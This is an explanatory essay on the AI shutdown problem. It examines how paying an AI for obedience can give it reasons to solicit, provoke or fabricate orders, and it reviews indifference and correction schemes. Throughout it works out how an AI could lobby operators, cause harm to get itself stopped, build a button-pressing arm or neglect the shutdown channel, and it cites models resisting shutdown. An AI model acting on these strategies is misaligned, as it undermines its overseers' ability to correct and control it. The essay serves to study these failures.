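# What goes wrong when an AI is paid more for obeying than for succeeding

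## What it means to pay an AI for obedience

An AI system that acts on its own, such as a robot or a program that writes and runs code, is usually scored on how well it does its job. Paying it for obedience means also scoring it on how well it follows orders. An order here is any instruction from an authorised person that the AI should obey, including a command to stop. The obedience score is a term in the reward that shapes the system during training, or in the utility function that the system maximises when it chooses what to do. If the AI scores more for obeying than for doing its job, it might gain more by getting hold of orders than by finishing its task.

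### Rewards, utilities and goals

A utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. When an agent is unsure what its act will lead to, expected utility theory says to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, the walker would still like a dry walk without the umbrella best and getting soaked least, but taking the umbrella would have an expected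 utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home.

So the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their ranking. Two AIs may both rank stopping on command above ignoring the command, yet behave differently before any command arrives, because stopping is worth more to one of them, relative to its task, than to the other. The obedience premium is how much more reward an AI gets for receiving and obeying an order than for carrying on with its task. If a robot gets a reward of 10 for completing a delivery and 12 for obeying an order to stop, the premium is 2.

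A reward is different from a utility, though people often use the words interchangeably. In reinforcement learning, a person or program scores what a system does, and training changes the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system may or may not come to care about the score itself. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that it generally will not, at least under one common family of training methods. In its example, a trainer presses a reward button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to this, such as those for spotting and grabbing litter. The AI could later work out what the button does and still have no particular reason to seize it.

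Experiments have produced simple cases of the same gap. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), simulated mice earned reward for reaching cheese. When the cheese was in the corner, heading for the corner earned the same reward as heading for the cheese. Some of the trained mice headed for the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the more general point that training selects behaviour, and that several different motivations can produce the behaviour that scores best. An AI rewarded for obeying might come to aim at carrying out whatever orders it receives, at having carried out as many orders as possible, or at the reward itself. These motivations may be indistinguishable during training, but an AI that aims only to carry out the orders it receives has no reason to seek more. *Clarifying the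 role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that AIs that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in deployment. A theorem about an agent that maximises a given utility function therefore applies to a trained model only to the extent that the model has acquired that function as its goal.

### Why designers pay for obedience at all

An AI that values only its task has a reason to avoid being stopped, even without a fear of death, because it can't finish the task once it has been stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes its co-author Stuart Russell on this point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

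In their model, a robot can bypass its off switch and carry out its plan at once, or it can announce the plan and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The plan is worth U to the robot, and being off is worth 0. Suppose the robot treats the person's decision as a chance event, like a power cut, and the plan goes ahead with probability p. Waiting is then worth p × U, while bypassing the switch is worth U. If the plan is worth 10 and the person allows it eight times in ten, waiting is worth 8 and bypassing the switch is worth 10. If the plan has positive value, any chance that the person will stop it gives the robot a reason to bypass the switch.

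The same logic applies to attempts to change the AI's goals. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that an agent usually serves its present goals better by continuing to pursue them, even when it understands that its programmers meant to give it different ones. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with people's attempts to correct, change or stop it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this argument doesn't show that staying switched on serves an AI's goals as a whole. It may serve one goal, but the AI may have many, including respect for people's wishes. The objection is sound as far as it goes, but designers still have to make sure that the AI has this respect and gives it enough weight. Rewarding obedience is one way to try. Designers can't assume that ordinary training will be enough. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu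 and colleagues (2026) found that one current model failed to stop in 11.7% of trials on a set of terminal tasks, and some models explained such failures by saying that the task came first.

### What exactly earns the payment

"Rewarding obedience" can mean at least four things, and they give an AI different things to gain.

A designer can reward an AI when an order arrives and the AI obeys it. In the basic design that Soares and colleagues examine, the AI receives its ordinary task payoff if nobody presses the shutdown button. If somebody presses it, the AI receives a high fixed payoff for shutting down and a lower one for carrying on. The high payoff is available only after a press, so an AI that prefers it to the task payoff stands to gain from a press. An AI that takes everyday orders could collect thousands of such payoffs, rather than the single one a shutdown button offers.

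A designer can instead reward the AI for *waiting for approval, whatever the answer*. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), the AI scores +1 for waiting for the person's decision, −1 for acting without it and −1 for switching itself off. The +1 is the same whether the person replies "go ahead" or "stop", so this score gives the AI no reason to prefer either answer. It does give the AI a reason to prefer having a decision to wait for. That is harmless in a single round with a single decision, but over a long job a designer would want to know whether the AI can create more occasions to ask.

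An AI can also be paid for its *readiness* to accept an order, in which case it can earn full pay even when no order comes. It does this by keeping the order channel working. The order channel is the route by which orders reach the AI and count as orders, such as a button, a message or an approval prompt. Nayebi's design also has a component of this kind, which deducts points when the AI's action changes how likely the off switch is to work. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes an older proposal called causal indifference, under which an agent prepares for every kind of instruction but does not try to influence which one it gets.

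Last, a designer can reward the AI when *it satisfies an instruction fixed in advance*. A user might ask for an answer "in under 200 words", and a program then counts the words and awards a point if the answer complies. A reward from a program that checks an explicit constraint is called a verifier reward. Because the instruction is set before the AI acts, the AI cannot raise its score on that exercise by getting somebody to issue another one. Much of the training that teaches language models to follow instructions is closer to this than to the shutdown button, so an argument about one does not automatically apply to the other.

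### Soliciting, provoking and fabricating

An AI that stands to gain from orders has three ways to obtain them.

Soliciting means prompting people for orders they would not otherwise have given. A waiter on commission does it by coming back every few minutes to ask whether the table would like another drink. The customers do order the drinks, and nobody has lied to them. An AI solicits orders by repeatedly asking needless questions and requesting needless approvals.

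Provoking means behaving badly or alarmingly so that people give an order. An AI that gains from being told to stop has a reason to do something that needs stopping, and some firefighters have set fires for a similar reason. A former seasonal firefighter in California admitted to setting at least 30 wildland fires in the summers of 2006 and 2007, and one of his motives was the overtime pay for fighting them, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California. The harm can be far greater than the pay. Firehouse's *Ex-Firefighter Gets 10 Years in Arizona Blaze* reports that a part-time firefighter, who told the authorities he was trying to make work for himself, started a fire in 2002 that merged with another and burned 469,000 acres.

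Fabricating means producing a false order or treating something that isn't an order as one. A mechanic fabricates when he writes "customer requested new brake pads" on the job sheet though the customer made no such request. An AI could fabricate an order by pressing its own button, forging a message from its operator, or reading a stray sentence in a document as a command.

Plenty of good behaviour also leads to orders. A warehouse robot that reports a cracked wheel and is then told to stop has caused that order, just as a robot that rams a shelf would. Soares and colleagues note that not every action that raises the chance of a button press is manipulative. Carey and Everitt require that an AI follow instructions without *inappropriately* influencing them, so much depends on which influence counts as inappropriate. One condition in their formal account, vigilance, is that the person asks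 for shutdown whenever the information they have suggests that letting the AI continue would be worse than stopping it. An AI that must secure vigilance will often have to report its own faults, which is a welcome form of influence. But Carey and Everitt concede that an AI could also meet the condition by manipulating the person into vigilance, provided that it did enough good elsewhere to make up for the harm.

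A workable rule of thumb is to ask whether the AI would have made the same report if obeying the resulting order earned it no extra reward. The answer is probably yes for the cracked wheel, but it is no for a robot that cracked the wheel itself or that reports every scuff as an emergency. The rule is hard to apply because an observer sees only the report, not what would have happened under a different reward.

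### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues turned these concerns into a short specification. In their model the AI acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again. They ask for a single utility function that does all of the following:

1. It gives the AI an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the AI no incentive to prevent a press.
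3. It gives the AI no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in any other way.
4. It gives the AI an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only so far as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects it has the AI pursue its ordinary task.

A large reward for obedience threatens the third requirement, that the AI not cause the button to be pressed. The first two requirements would be easy to meet without it. If shutting down after a press is worth an enormous amount, the AI will neither ignore the button nor guard it, but it will want the button pressed. *Corrigibility* presents this as one of a pair of theorems, the other being that too small a reward gives the AI a reason to prevent the press.

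Researchers disagree about how dangerous it would be for an AI to have an incentive to get itself shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that seeks its own shutdown as fairly safe, but not very useful, since it switches itself off when it should be working. Soares and colleagues call the incentive potentially very dangerous. Much of the difference depends on whether the AI can press the shutdown button itself. If it can, its owners lose the work it would have done. Otherwise it needs a person to press the button, and because people do that when something has gone wrong, the AI has an incentive to make something go wrong.

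Later writers have mostly kept the requirement. Nayebi restates it, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) asks for an AI that neither blocks nor forces the activation of its shutdown mechanism. Thorstad drops it, arguing that encouraging shutdown need not be undesirable when the AI's own actions would lead to catastrophe. Read literally, the third requirement does seem to forbid even an incentive to report a dangerous fault, because the report might lead someone to press the shutdown button. But it was mainly meant to rule out an AI that tries to get the button pressed for the reward that follows.

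### The main positions

Soares and colleagues hold that if an AI is rewarded sufficiently more for obeying an order than for doing its task, it has a reason to cause orders, by harmful means if necessary. Defenders of indifference would remove this premium, so that the AI expects the same payoff whether or not an order comes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would have the AI obey because a person's order is evidence of what that person wants. In what they call an assistance game, the AI's payoff is the human's own utility, which the AI does not fully know. Nayebi keeps a separate reward for deference, ranks it above the task, and adds rewards for honesty, caution and keeping the off switch working. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) goes further and proposes making shutdown the AI's primary goal, with useful work as either a secondary goal or something the AI must do to be shut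 down. Another approach is to keep the premium but withhold it for any order the AI itself brought about, which requires a way to identify those orders. Where training rewards obedience only to instructions fixed beforehand, one can argue that the AI never gets the chance to gain from an extra order, and that the worry therefore depends entirely on how the trained model generalises.

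## The case that extra pay for obedience gives a reason to cause orders

In the earlier example, a robot earns 10 for completing a delivery and 12 for obeying an order to stop. If nobody intervenes, it will probably finish the delivery and earn 10. If it can do something along the way that makes an order more likely, it improves its chance of earning 12 but sets back the delivery. Soares and colleagues proved that when the reward for obeying is high enough, the better chance of earning it outweighs the setback. Their proof, a few lines of algebra, also shows how high the reward must be.

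### The proof

In the three-step model, the AI acts, the programmers decide whether to press the shutdown button, and the AI acts again. The AI knows how likely a press is after each possible first act, and it chooses the first act with the highest expected payoff. The payoff for shutting down after a press is fixed at c.

Because c is higher than the payoff for disobeying, the AI always shuts down after a press, whether c is above or below the task payoff. A designer who only wants the AI to stop when told can therefore make disobedience worth very little, without adding an obedience premium. The size of c relative to the task payoff matters earlier, when the AI chooses its first act before anyone has pressed the button.

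Suppose the AI's ordinary first act leads to a task payoff of v if no order comes, and an order comes with probability p. Its expected payoff is then

(1 − p) × v + p × c.

Suppose it could instead do something that raises the probability of an order by δ but gets in the way of the task, lowering the task payoff by χ. Its expected payoff would be

(1 − p − δ) × (v − χ) + (p + δ) × c.

Subtracting the ordinary act's payoff from this leaves

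δ × (c − v + χ) − (1 − p) × χ.

Every point that the designer adds to c raises this difference by δ. However large the cost χ is, some value of c therefore makes the difference positive, and from there on the AI does better by causing orders. That is Theorem 2 of Soares and colleagues. Solving for c gives the threshold. Causing orders pays when

c > v − χ + (1 − p) × χ / δ.

Theorem 1, on payoffs that are too low, is the mirror image, and it is the one whose proof Soares and colleagues write out in full. There the AI can pay χ to *lower* the probability of an order by δ. The same steps show that preventing orders pays when

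c < v − χ − (1 − p) × χ / δ.

The threshold for causing orders is easier to read as a limit on the obedience premium, which is c − v. Rearranged, it says that causing orders pays when the premium is greater than

χ × (1 − p − δ) / δ.

The term in brackets is the chance that no order comes when the AI tries to cause one. The largest premium a designer can safely offer is therefore the cost of the attempt times the chance that it fails, divided by how much the attempt raises the chance of an order.

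### Soliciting, provoking and fabricating in numbers

The table applies the formula to the delivery robot, with v = 10 and a default order probability of p = 0.1. The costs and probabilities are illustrative. The robot might solicit orders by stopping at every corner to ask whether to continue, provoke them by ramming shelves, or fabricate them by sending itself a stop signal that its log records as genuine.

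| What the robot does | Task cost χ | Added chance of an order δ | Pays when c is above | Expected payoff if c = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just delivers | 0 | 0 | – | 10.2 |
| Solicits orders | 0.5 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| Provokes orders | 3 | 0.8 | 10.375 | 11.5 |
| Fabricates orders | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10.0 | 12.0 |

With a payoff of 12 for obeying, all three ways of causing orders beat honest work, and fabricating them beats the other two. If the designer makes the order channel impossible to forge, the robot's next best choice is to provoke an order by ramming shelves. Ramming harms the delivery six times as much as soliciting an order with needless questions, but people nearly always stop a robot that rams shelves and often just answer one that asks questions. Provoking also becomes worthwhile at a smaller premium for obedience than soliciting does.

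Soares and colleagues warn that an AI that cannot press its own shutdown button might deliberately cause harm to get the programmers to press it. This incentive grows stronger as the programmers get better at noticing and stopping harm, because harm then leads them to give the order more reliably.

Part of the result depends on the model's assumption that the payoff c is a fixed sum, so the robot loses nothing for damaged shelves once the order arrives. A designer could deduct the damage from the obedience payoff as well. The robot would then gain from causing orders only when c is greater than v + χ/δ, which puts the thresholds at about 11.7 for soliciting, 13.75 for provoking and 10.1 for fabricating. Provoking becomes by far the least attractive. However, the deduction works only if the designer can measure the damage, and it has little effect on fabrication, which does so little damage.

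### The safe premium shrinks to nothing

To stay under the threshold, a designer must set the premium by the easiest way of causing orders that the AI can find, not the typical one. If soliciting an order adds 0.3 to its chance and costs 0.5, the designer can offer a premium of up to 1.0. If the AI learns to solicit at a cost of only 0.05, the limit falls to 0.1. If the cost stays at 0.5 but the AI becomes more persuasive and adds 0.6 to the chance, the limit falls from 1.0 to 0.25. If the attempt is certain to succeed, the limit is zero whatever the attempt costs, because in this model the AI bears the cost only when no order comes. The limit is also zero if the attempt costs nothing. In both cases, any premium above zero gives the AI a reason to solicit orders.

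Soares and colleagues make the same point in a footnote. The payoff that removes both incentives equals the most the AI could have earned from its task if no order had come. A payoff near that value may be enough when manipulation is difficult, but it has to be closer as manipulation gets easier. A more capable AI will probably find easier and more reliable ways to influence people, so a premium that was harmless in one system may be harmful in its successor.

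The designer also has to match a task payoff that, as Soares and colleagues observe, may be unknown when designers build the system and may vary wildly while it runs. An AI that wins the lottery gains a reason to prevent its shutdown, and one whose prospects worsen gains a reason to cause it. Suppose the delivery robot gets exactly 10 for obeying. There is no premium while the delivery is also worth 10. If the robot then gets stuck behind a locked door and its delivery is worth only 6, obeying is worth 4 more than carrying on, a premium nobody intended. With the costs in the table, soliciting an order would now be worthwhile at any payoff for obeying above 7.0.

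An AI that receives the same payoff for obeying any order gains more by obeying than by succeeding at any task worth less than that payoff. It may therefore have the strongest reason to seek interruptions during its least valuable tasks.

The formulas suggest that when orders are rare, a designer who doesn't know v should err toward setting c too low, even though a high c would ensure that the AI never guards the button. With p = 0.1, an attempt to prevent orders can remove at most a 0.1 chance, while an attempt to cause them can add up to 0.9. If the robot could remove the whole 0.1 by giving up 0.2 in payoff, prevention would be worthwhile only when c is below 8.0. So c can be 2 below the task payoff without giving the robot a reason to prevent orders, but any c above the task payoff gives it a reason to cause them if it can fabricate orders with as little loss of payoff as the table assumes.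 The safe range below the task payoff shrinks as prevention becomes easier. If the robot gives up only 0.02, prevention is worthwhile whenever c is below 9.8.

### Two toy worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test that shows this incentive in a small maze. An agent walks across a grid towards a goal and must pass a tile that interrupts it half the time. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. The aim is an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions.

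*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) uses a similar grid to show what different rewards encourage. The tile may now trigger a shutdown request, which the agent can refuse. If the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, it does best by walking straight there and refusing any request. If the designer forbids or penalises refusal, it does best by detouring to disable the requests. If the designer instead rewards it for accepting shutdown, it does best by looping back over the tile until a request comes. The grid has no people to deceive or property to damage, so the agent causes this order only by moving around.

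Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated a richer case and varied the payoff step by step. An AI runs a car factory for 25 steps, and in each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. People like petrol cars at first but gradually turn against them, and at the end of the sixth step they press a button that tells the AI to stop making them. A petrol car earns the AI 2 before the press and −2 after it, while an electric car always earns 1. The order corrects what the AI produces rather than switching it off, but the AI can still gain or lose depending on when the button is pressed.

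The AI can also build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later order. In most of Holtman's runs, one step of lobbying moves the order by 0.6 steps. The AI can run a copy of the simulation before it acts, so it foresees everything perfectly. Its discount factor is 0.9, so it values a reward one step away at nine-tenths of the same reward now.

With the original rewards, the AI lobbied to delay the order whenever lobbying had any effect. When Holtman made lobbying powerful enough, the order never came. Holtman then kept the power of lobbying at 0.6 and varied the reward for an electric car after the order.

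| Reward per electric car after the order | What the AI did |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Lobbied for a later order from the first step |
| 1.0 | Built petrol cars for one step, then lobbied for a later order |
| 1.5 | Built petrol cars for three steps, then lobbied for a later order |
| 2.0 | Did not lobby |
| 2.5 | Built petrol cars for three steps, then lobbied for an earlier order |
| 3.0 and 3.5 | Lobbied for an earlier order from the first step |

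At 2.0 the AI earns 20 a step both before and after the order, so it has nothing to gain by moving the date and would lose a car by trying. At 2.5 it earns 25 a step after the order. If it lobbies in two steps, it loses two petrol cars, worth 4, but brings the order forward by one step, which gains it 5. Discounting shrinks the gain a little more than the loss, because the gain comes later, but the gain is still slightly larger.

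By the same arithmetic, the AI would break even on lobbying at a reward of about 2.47. Holtman's sweep used steps of 0.5, so it skipped the narrow range above 2.0 where lobbying loses the AI more reward than it gains. That range is equivalent to the safe premium from the formula, and it too would shrink if lobbying used up less reward or became more powerful.

Holtman suggests reading the order as a new law against selling petrol cars and the rewards as profit margins. A manufacturer that will make more money under the new law has a reason to campaign for it. The simulated AI has no incentive to disobey the order at any setting, and it always switches to electric cars immediately after the button press. It manipulates people only to influence when they give the order.

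The balance at 2.0 is also awkward to use. Holtman points out that designers have to build it into the reward before the AI starts, because if people choose the value only when they press the button, the AI can lobby them about the value too. To fix this, Holtman has the AI calculate the compensating amount itself.

### Thornley's three theorems

The argument so far concerns agents that maximise expected utility. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about a wider class of agents, assuming only that their preferences follow certain patterns. None of the theorems involves a payment for obeying, but together they show how little it takes for an agent to have a reason to interfere with its orders.

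The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave a button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, where its choice changes only the chance of a press. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what would happen without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what would happen after one. If the agent prefers a press because it is paid more for obeying than for succeeding, it will therefore try to cause one.

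The theorem has six conditions, most of them mild. The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer. Its preferences are transitive, meaning that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. It would rather have a better chance of what it prefers. It doesn't mind if probability shifts between two prospects that it rates equally. It thinks at least one step ahead. And it doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button if everything else turns out the same. Thornley considers this last condition the natural one to violate, by training the agent to be averse to interference, but doubts that anyone could be confident the aversion was general and strong enough.

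Interference is free in this setting, which corresponds to χ = 0 in the threshold formula. That is why the slightest preference is enough.

The Second Theorem concerns how discriminating an agent is, meaning how many differences between outcomes it cares about. It assumes that, given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or rates them exactly equal, and that its preferences are transitive and don't depend on what else is on offer. If such an agent rates two prospects equally and prefers a third to one of them, it must also prefer the third to the other.

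Thornley illustrates this with an AI that discovers facts. Its run can be short or long, and it can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Since the AI prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, it can rate at most 6 of those pairs as equal. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one length of run to the other, and so it often has a preference about whether somebody presses the button. Thornley admits that the example is too precise, but a useful agent will have many such preferences even if their pattern is less neat.

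The theorem does not determine whether those preferences favor the short run or the long run. If the AI only counts facts, it prefers the short run in 15 of the 36 pairs and the long run in 15. In practice, a long run usually yields more facts, so the AI will mostly want to avoid shutdown. Now suppose that an order ends every short run and that obeying it is worth as much as two extra facts. The AI then prefers the short run in 26 pairs and the long run in only 6. For example, it prefers a run that an order ends after four facts to a full run with five.

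The Third Theorem concerns patient agents, which will accept less now to get more later, as any agent must to carry out a long task. It keeps the conditions of the Second Theorem and adds that the agent doesn't distinguish between two histories with the same payoff at every step and the same moment of shutdown. Thornley shows that such an agent will in some cases give up part of its present payoff to prevent or cause a later press, and that a more patient agent will give up more.

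In Thornley's worked example of preventing shutdown, a fact-finding AI that would rather discover 101 facts in the second step than 50 in the first will give up those 50 facts to avoid being shut down before the second step.

The half of the theorem about causing orders works the same way. Suppose an AI would rather earn 10 now and then obey a shutdown order than earn 10 now and 10 in the next step. Suppose it is also patient enough to prefer earning 10 and then 10 to earning 15 and then 4. By transitivity, it prefers earning 10 and then obeying an order to earning 15 and then 4. It will therefore give up 5 points now to cause an order that stops it before a poor second step.

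The more patient an AI is, the more it values a distant premium. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values a premium of 2 that lies ten steps away at about 0.7. With a discount factor of 0.99, it values the same premium at about 1.8, so it would be willing to do more than twice as much damage to its present work to secure it. Designers could avoid this by training impatient agents, but those agents would be less useful, because an AI that ignores distant rewards is bad at long projects.

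### What the argument assumes

The proofs are sound, so the only room for dispute is whether their assumptions fit a given AI. The first assumption is that the AI plans, meaning that it foresees that its behaviour affects the chance of an order and chooses its behaviour partly for that reason. Thornley thinks an agent that couldn't look even one step ahead would be of little use. But an AI may look ahead in its task and still obey only out of habit, with no desire for the payoff. Thornley's theorems don't show whether training produces the habit or the desire, because they start from the preferences of an already trained agent.

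Thorstad raises a related objection to the First Theorem. A dog that has picked up something disgusting prefers to eat it, but prefers to drop it if its owner tells it to. An AI could likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when someone asks it to. It might also take the request as a sign that carrying on would be dangerous.

This is a good reply to the claim that a useful AI must resist orders, but it doesn't help much with an obedience premium. Thorstad's dog prefers eating the rubbish it finds to dropping it on command, and prefers dropping it to disobeying, so it has no reason to want the command. If the owner gave it steak every time it dropped something on command, it would have a reason to look for more rubbish. The dog obeys perfectly with or without the steak, so its behaviour differs only before the owner gives the command.

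A second assumption is that the AI can affect the order channel. If nothing it does changes the chance of an order, then δ is zero, and no premium makes trying worthwhile. For example, if an operator stops a machine at six o'clock every evening, the machine can't influence the order unless it can change the clock. But people give most useful orders in response to what the AI does and reports, so it can influence them. Holtman treats the power to lobby as depending together on the AI's intelligence, the loopholes in its constraints and how well people and their institutions resist pressure. Careful institutions can therefore keep δ small and χ large for a time, but a designer who relies on them risks their failing to keep pace with the AI.

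The argument also assumes that the order itself triggers the payment. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* shows why this assumption matters. It models an AI that values its task and its own shutdown separately and adds the two values. Unless the value the AI places on shutdown depends on the person's command, it will in some cases block a shutdown the person wants, or shut itself down when the person wants it running. The paper's solution is a bonus for matching the command, which is the same whether the command is to shut down or to stay on. The bonus can be larger than anything at stake in the task without creating an obedience premium, because the AI can earn it under either command.

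A designer can also create a premium by accident when an AI learns these values from examples of what people prefer. If the examples leave out what the person commanded, the AI will learn to value either shutting down or staying on in general, depending on which the examples favour. If it learns to value shutting down, it has a reason to get itself shut down, even though the people who supplied the examples only wanted it to obey.

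The proof that the matching bonus works assumes that the AI can't influence the person's command. If it can, its task payoff matters again. If the AI earns the bonus either way but loses unfinished work worth 10 points when it shuts down, it does better when the person wants it on. It would then have a reason to prevent an order to stop, and no reason to cause one.

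## Paying the same whether or not an order comes

If the safe obedience premium shrinks towards zero as an AI gets better at influencing people, a designer might as well aim for indifference, a premium of zero, from the start. A fixed payoff for obeying can't adjust as the value of the task changes, so Stuart Armstrong, one of Soares's co-authors, proposed that the AI calculate the adjustment itself. The AI would receive compensation for any payoff it loses because of an order and forfeit any it gains, so its payoff would be the same whether or not an order comes.

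### The correction term

Soares and colleagues build this idea into their three-step model. If nobody presses the shutdown button, the AI gets its task utility as usual. If somebody does, it gets a shutdown utility, which favours shutting down over carrying on, plus a correction that depends on its first act, a₁:

f(a₁) = E[task utility given no press] − E[shutdown utility given a press]

E is the expected value if the AI takes that first act. The first term is a bonus that makes up for the lost task, so the AI has no reason to prevent a press. The second is a penalty that takes back whatever shutting down would have earned, so the AI has no reason to cause one.

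Suppose the delivery robot's task is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 12. Adding a correction of −2 when the robot shuts down leaves it with 10 either way. A longer job needs a separate correction for every possible history. If the robot gets stuck behind the locked door and its delivery is now worth only 6, the correction becomes −6 and the robot ends up with 6 either way, so there is no accidental premium for shutting down.

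The correction doesn't weaken obedience after a press, because the robot receives the same −2 whatever it does next. If carrying on was worth 0 and shutting down was worth 12 before the correction, they are now worth −2 and 10.

Theorem 4 says that this AI will pay nothing, however little, to change the chance of a press. The proof is short. Call the expected task payoff without an order v, the expected shutdown utility s, and the chance of an order p. After an order the AI expects s + (v − s), which is v. Its overall expectation is therefore

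(1 − p) × v + p × v = v.

The chance of an order no longer affects the choice, so the AI picks the act with the highest v. The table applies this to the delivery robot.

| What the robot does | Chance of an order | Payoff if obeying earns a fixed 12 | Payoff with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just delivers | 0.1 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Solicits orders | 0.4 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Provokes orders | 0.9 | 11.5 | 7.0 |
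| Fabricates orders | 1.0 | 12.0 | 9.9 |

Honest work now comes out on top, and the order of the other three follows the damage each does to the delivery.

According to Theorem 5, until the button is pressed, the AI behaves exactly like one that cares only about its task and believes no press will come. It won't waste effort on steering its operators, but it also won't prepare for an order it can see coming. Indifference removes the good reasons for causing an order as well as the bad ones, so a robot with a cracked wheel won't spend even a second on a report whose only effect would be to get it stopped.

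### The arm that presses the button on tails

Soares and colleagues themselves found a loophole in the correction. It gives the AI the reward it would expect *given that nobody presses the button*, and the AI can change what that condition implies.

In one example, a task is worth 10 to the AI if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the AI just watches, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. It could instead build a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Once the arm exists, an unpressed button means that the coin landed heads, so the expected task utility given no press is 10. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, the AI shuts down, and the correction brings its payoff up to 10 as well. Building the arm raises the AI's expected utility from 5 to 10, although the coin is no more likely to land heads.

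This doesn't contradict Theorem 4, because the AI is still indifferent to the probability of a press in itself. But it would give up almost 5 points of task payoff to make presses coincide with bad luck.

The arm is worth more to the AI when the odds are worse. An AI facing a one-in-a-million jackpot could arrange to have itself switched off in every other case and count the jackpot as won. It has the reverse incentive to remove an arm that already presses the button on heads, or to change its programmers if they tend to stop it just when things are going very well by its own standards.

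Soares and colleagues point out that an AI that can't reach its own button could still get people to press it, by committing in advance to destructive acts whenever it gets a disappointing result. Suppose the delivery robot's parcel has a one-in-five chance of breaking on the way, which would make the delivery worthless. A robot that just delivers expects 8. If it commits to ramming the shelves whenever the parcel breaks, and the operator always responds by stopping it, every uninterrupted run delivers an intact parcel, so the robot expects 10 whether or not it is stopped. Even if the operator reacts only four times in five, the robot expects about 9.5. The robot therefore again has a reason to provoke the operator, and to prefer one who reacts reliably to damage.

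The fault lies in conditioning on the button not being pressed, which treats a press as if it could undo the bad news that triggered it. Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which recommends acts that would be good news to learn about, and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem. Causal versions of indifference follow that suggestion.

### Nothing spent on keeping the button working

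The other failure concerns what happens after an order, and Soares and colleagues think it is harder to fix. Their Theorem 6 compares an act that is better for the task with one that is better for shutting down properly. The AI always picks the first, however small its advantage for the task and however much it harms the shutdown.

Their example is an AI that runs a building site and writes the software for its heavy machinery. Suppose that making the machines halt on command would lower the AI's task payoff by 0.01 points, and that machines that kept running after the shutdown button was pressed would lower its shutdown utility by 1,000 points.

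| Software | Task payoff | Shutdown utility | Correction | Payoff after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines halt on command | 9.99 | 12 | −2.01 | 9.99 |
| Machines ignore the command | 10 | −988 | 998 | 10 |

The correction makes up for the whole loss, so the AI saves the 0.01 and leaves the machines unable to respond to the button. It would be just as unwilling to repair a broken button or make sure its successors obey. If nobody maintains the channel that carries orders, it will eventually fail, and the AI's attitude toward orders will no longer matter because none will get through.

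Telling the AI to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else does not solve the problem, because it might then spend most of its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Armstrong's own version of the technique avoids the failure, according to Soares and colleagues, but the AI still acts as if it held false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

### Holtman's balancing layer

Holtman set out to repair both faults. Instead of relying on a hand-set reward, the AI in the simulated car factory now calculates the balance at the moment of the order:

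correction = V(old reward) − V(new reward)

V(old reward) is what the AI could still earn from the moment people press the button if its old reward stayed in force. V(new reward) is what it can earn from then on under the reward that the order brings in. The AI receives the correction once, in the step when people press the button, and its total from that step on comes to V(old reward).

With this layer, the AI did not lobby at any level of lobbying power tested, from 0.2 to 5 steps per attempt. It built petrol cars for six steps, then switched to electric cars when people pressed the button on schedule.

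Both values start from the present, whereas the formula in Soares and colleagues goes back to just before the press and calculates what would have followed without one. Holtman tried that formula in the factory, and it failed because the simulated AI foresees the order with certainty. "Given no press" therefore has zero probability, and the expected value is undefined. The fabricating robot in the first table has the same problem because its order is also certain. When Holtman dropped the condition but still counted from one step back, the AI lobbied for an earlier order once lobbying was powerful enough. The calculation replayed the AI's last action, building nine petrol cars, which were worth 18 under the old reward and −18 under the new one. The order therefore brought a bonus of 36, and the AI lobbied to get it as soon as possible.

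Holtman also simulated the mechanical arm. The AI could gamble on making twenty cars or none, after building an arm that took no resources to build and would press the button if the AI lost. With the older formula, the AI gambled at every probability of winning that Holtman tried, even 0.3. With the new layer, it gambled at 0.6 and above, was indifferent at 0.5 and declined below that. So the layer removes the reward for gambling at bad odds, but the AI will still gamble at good odds, even though the arm will press the button if it loses. By the same reasoning, an AI that could gamble without the arm would have no reason to spend resources on one.

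#### What the proof covers

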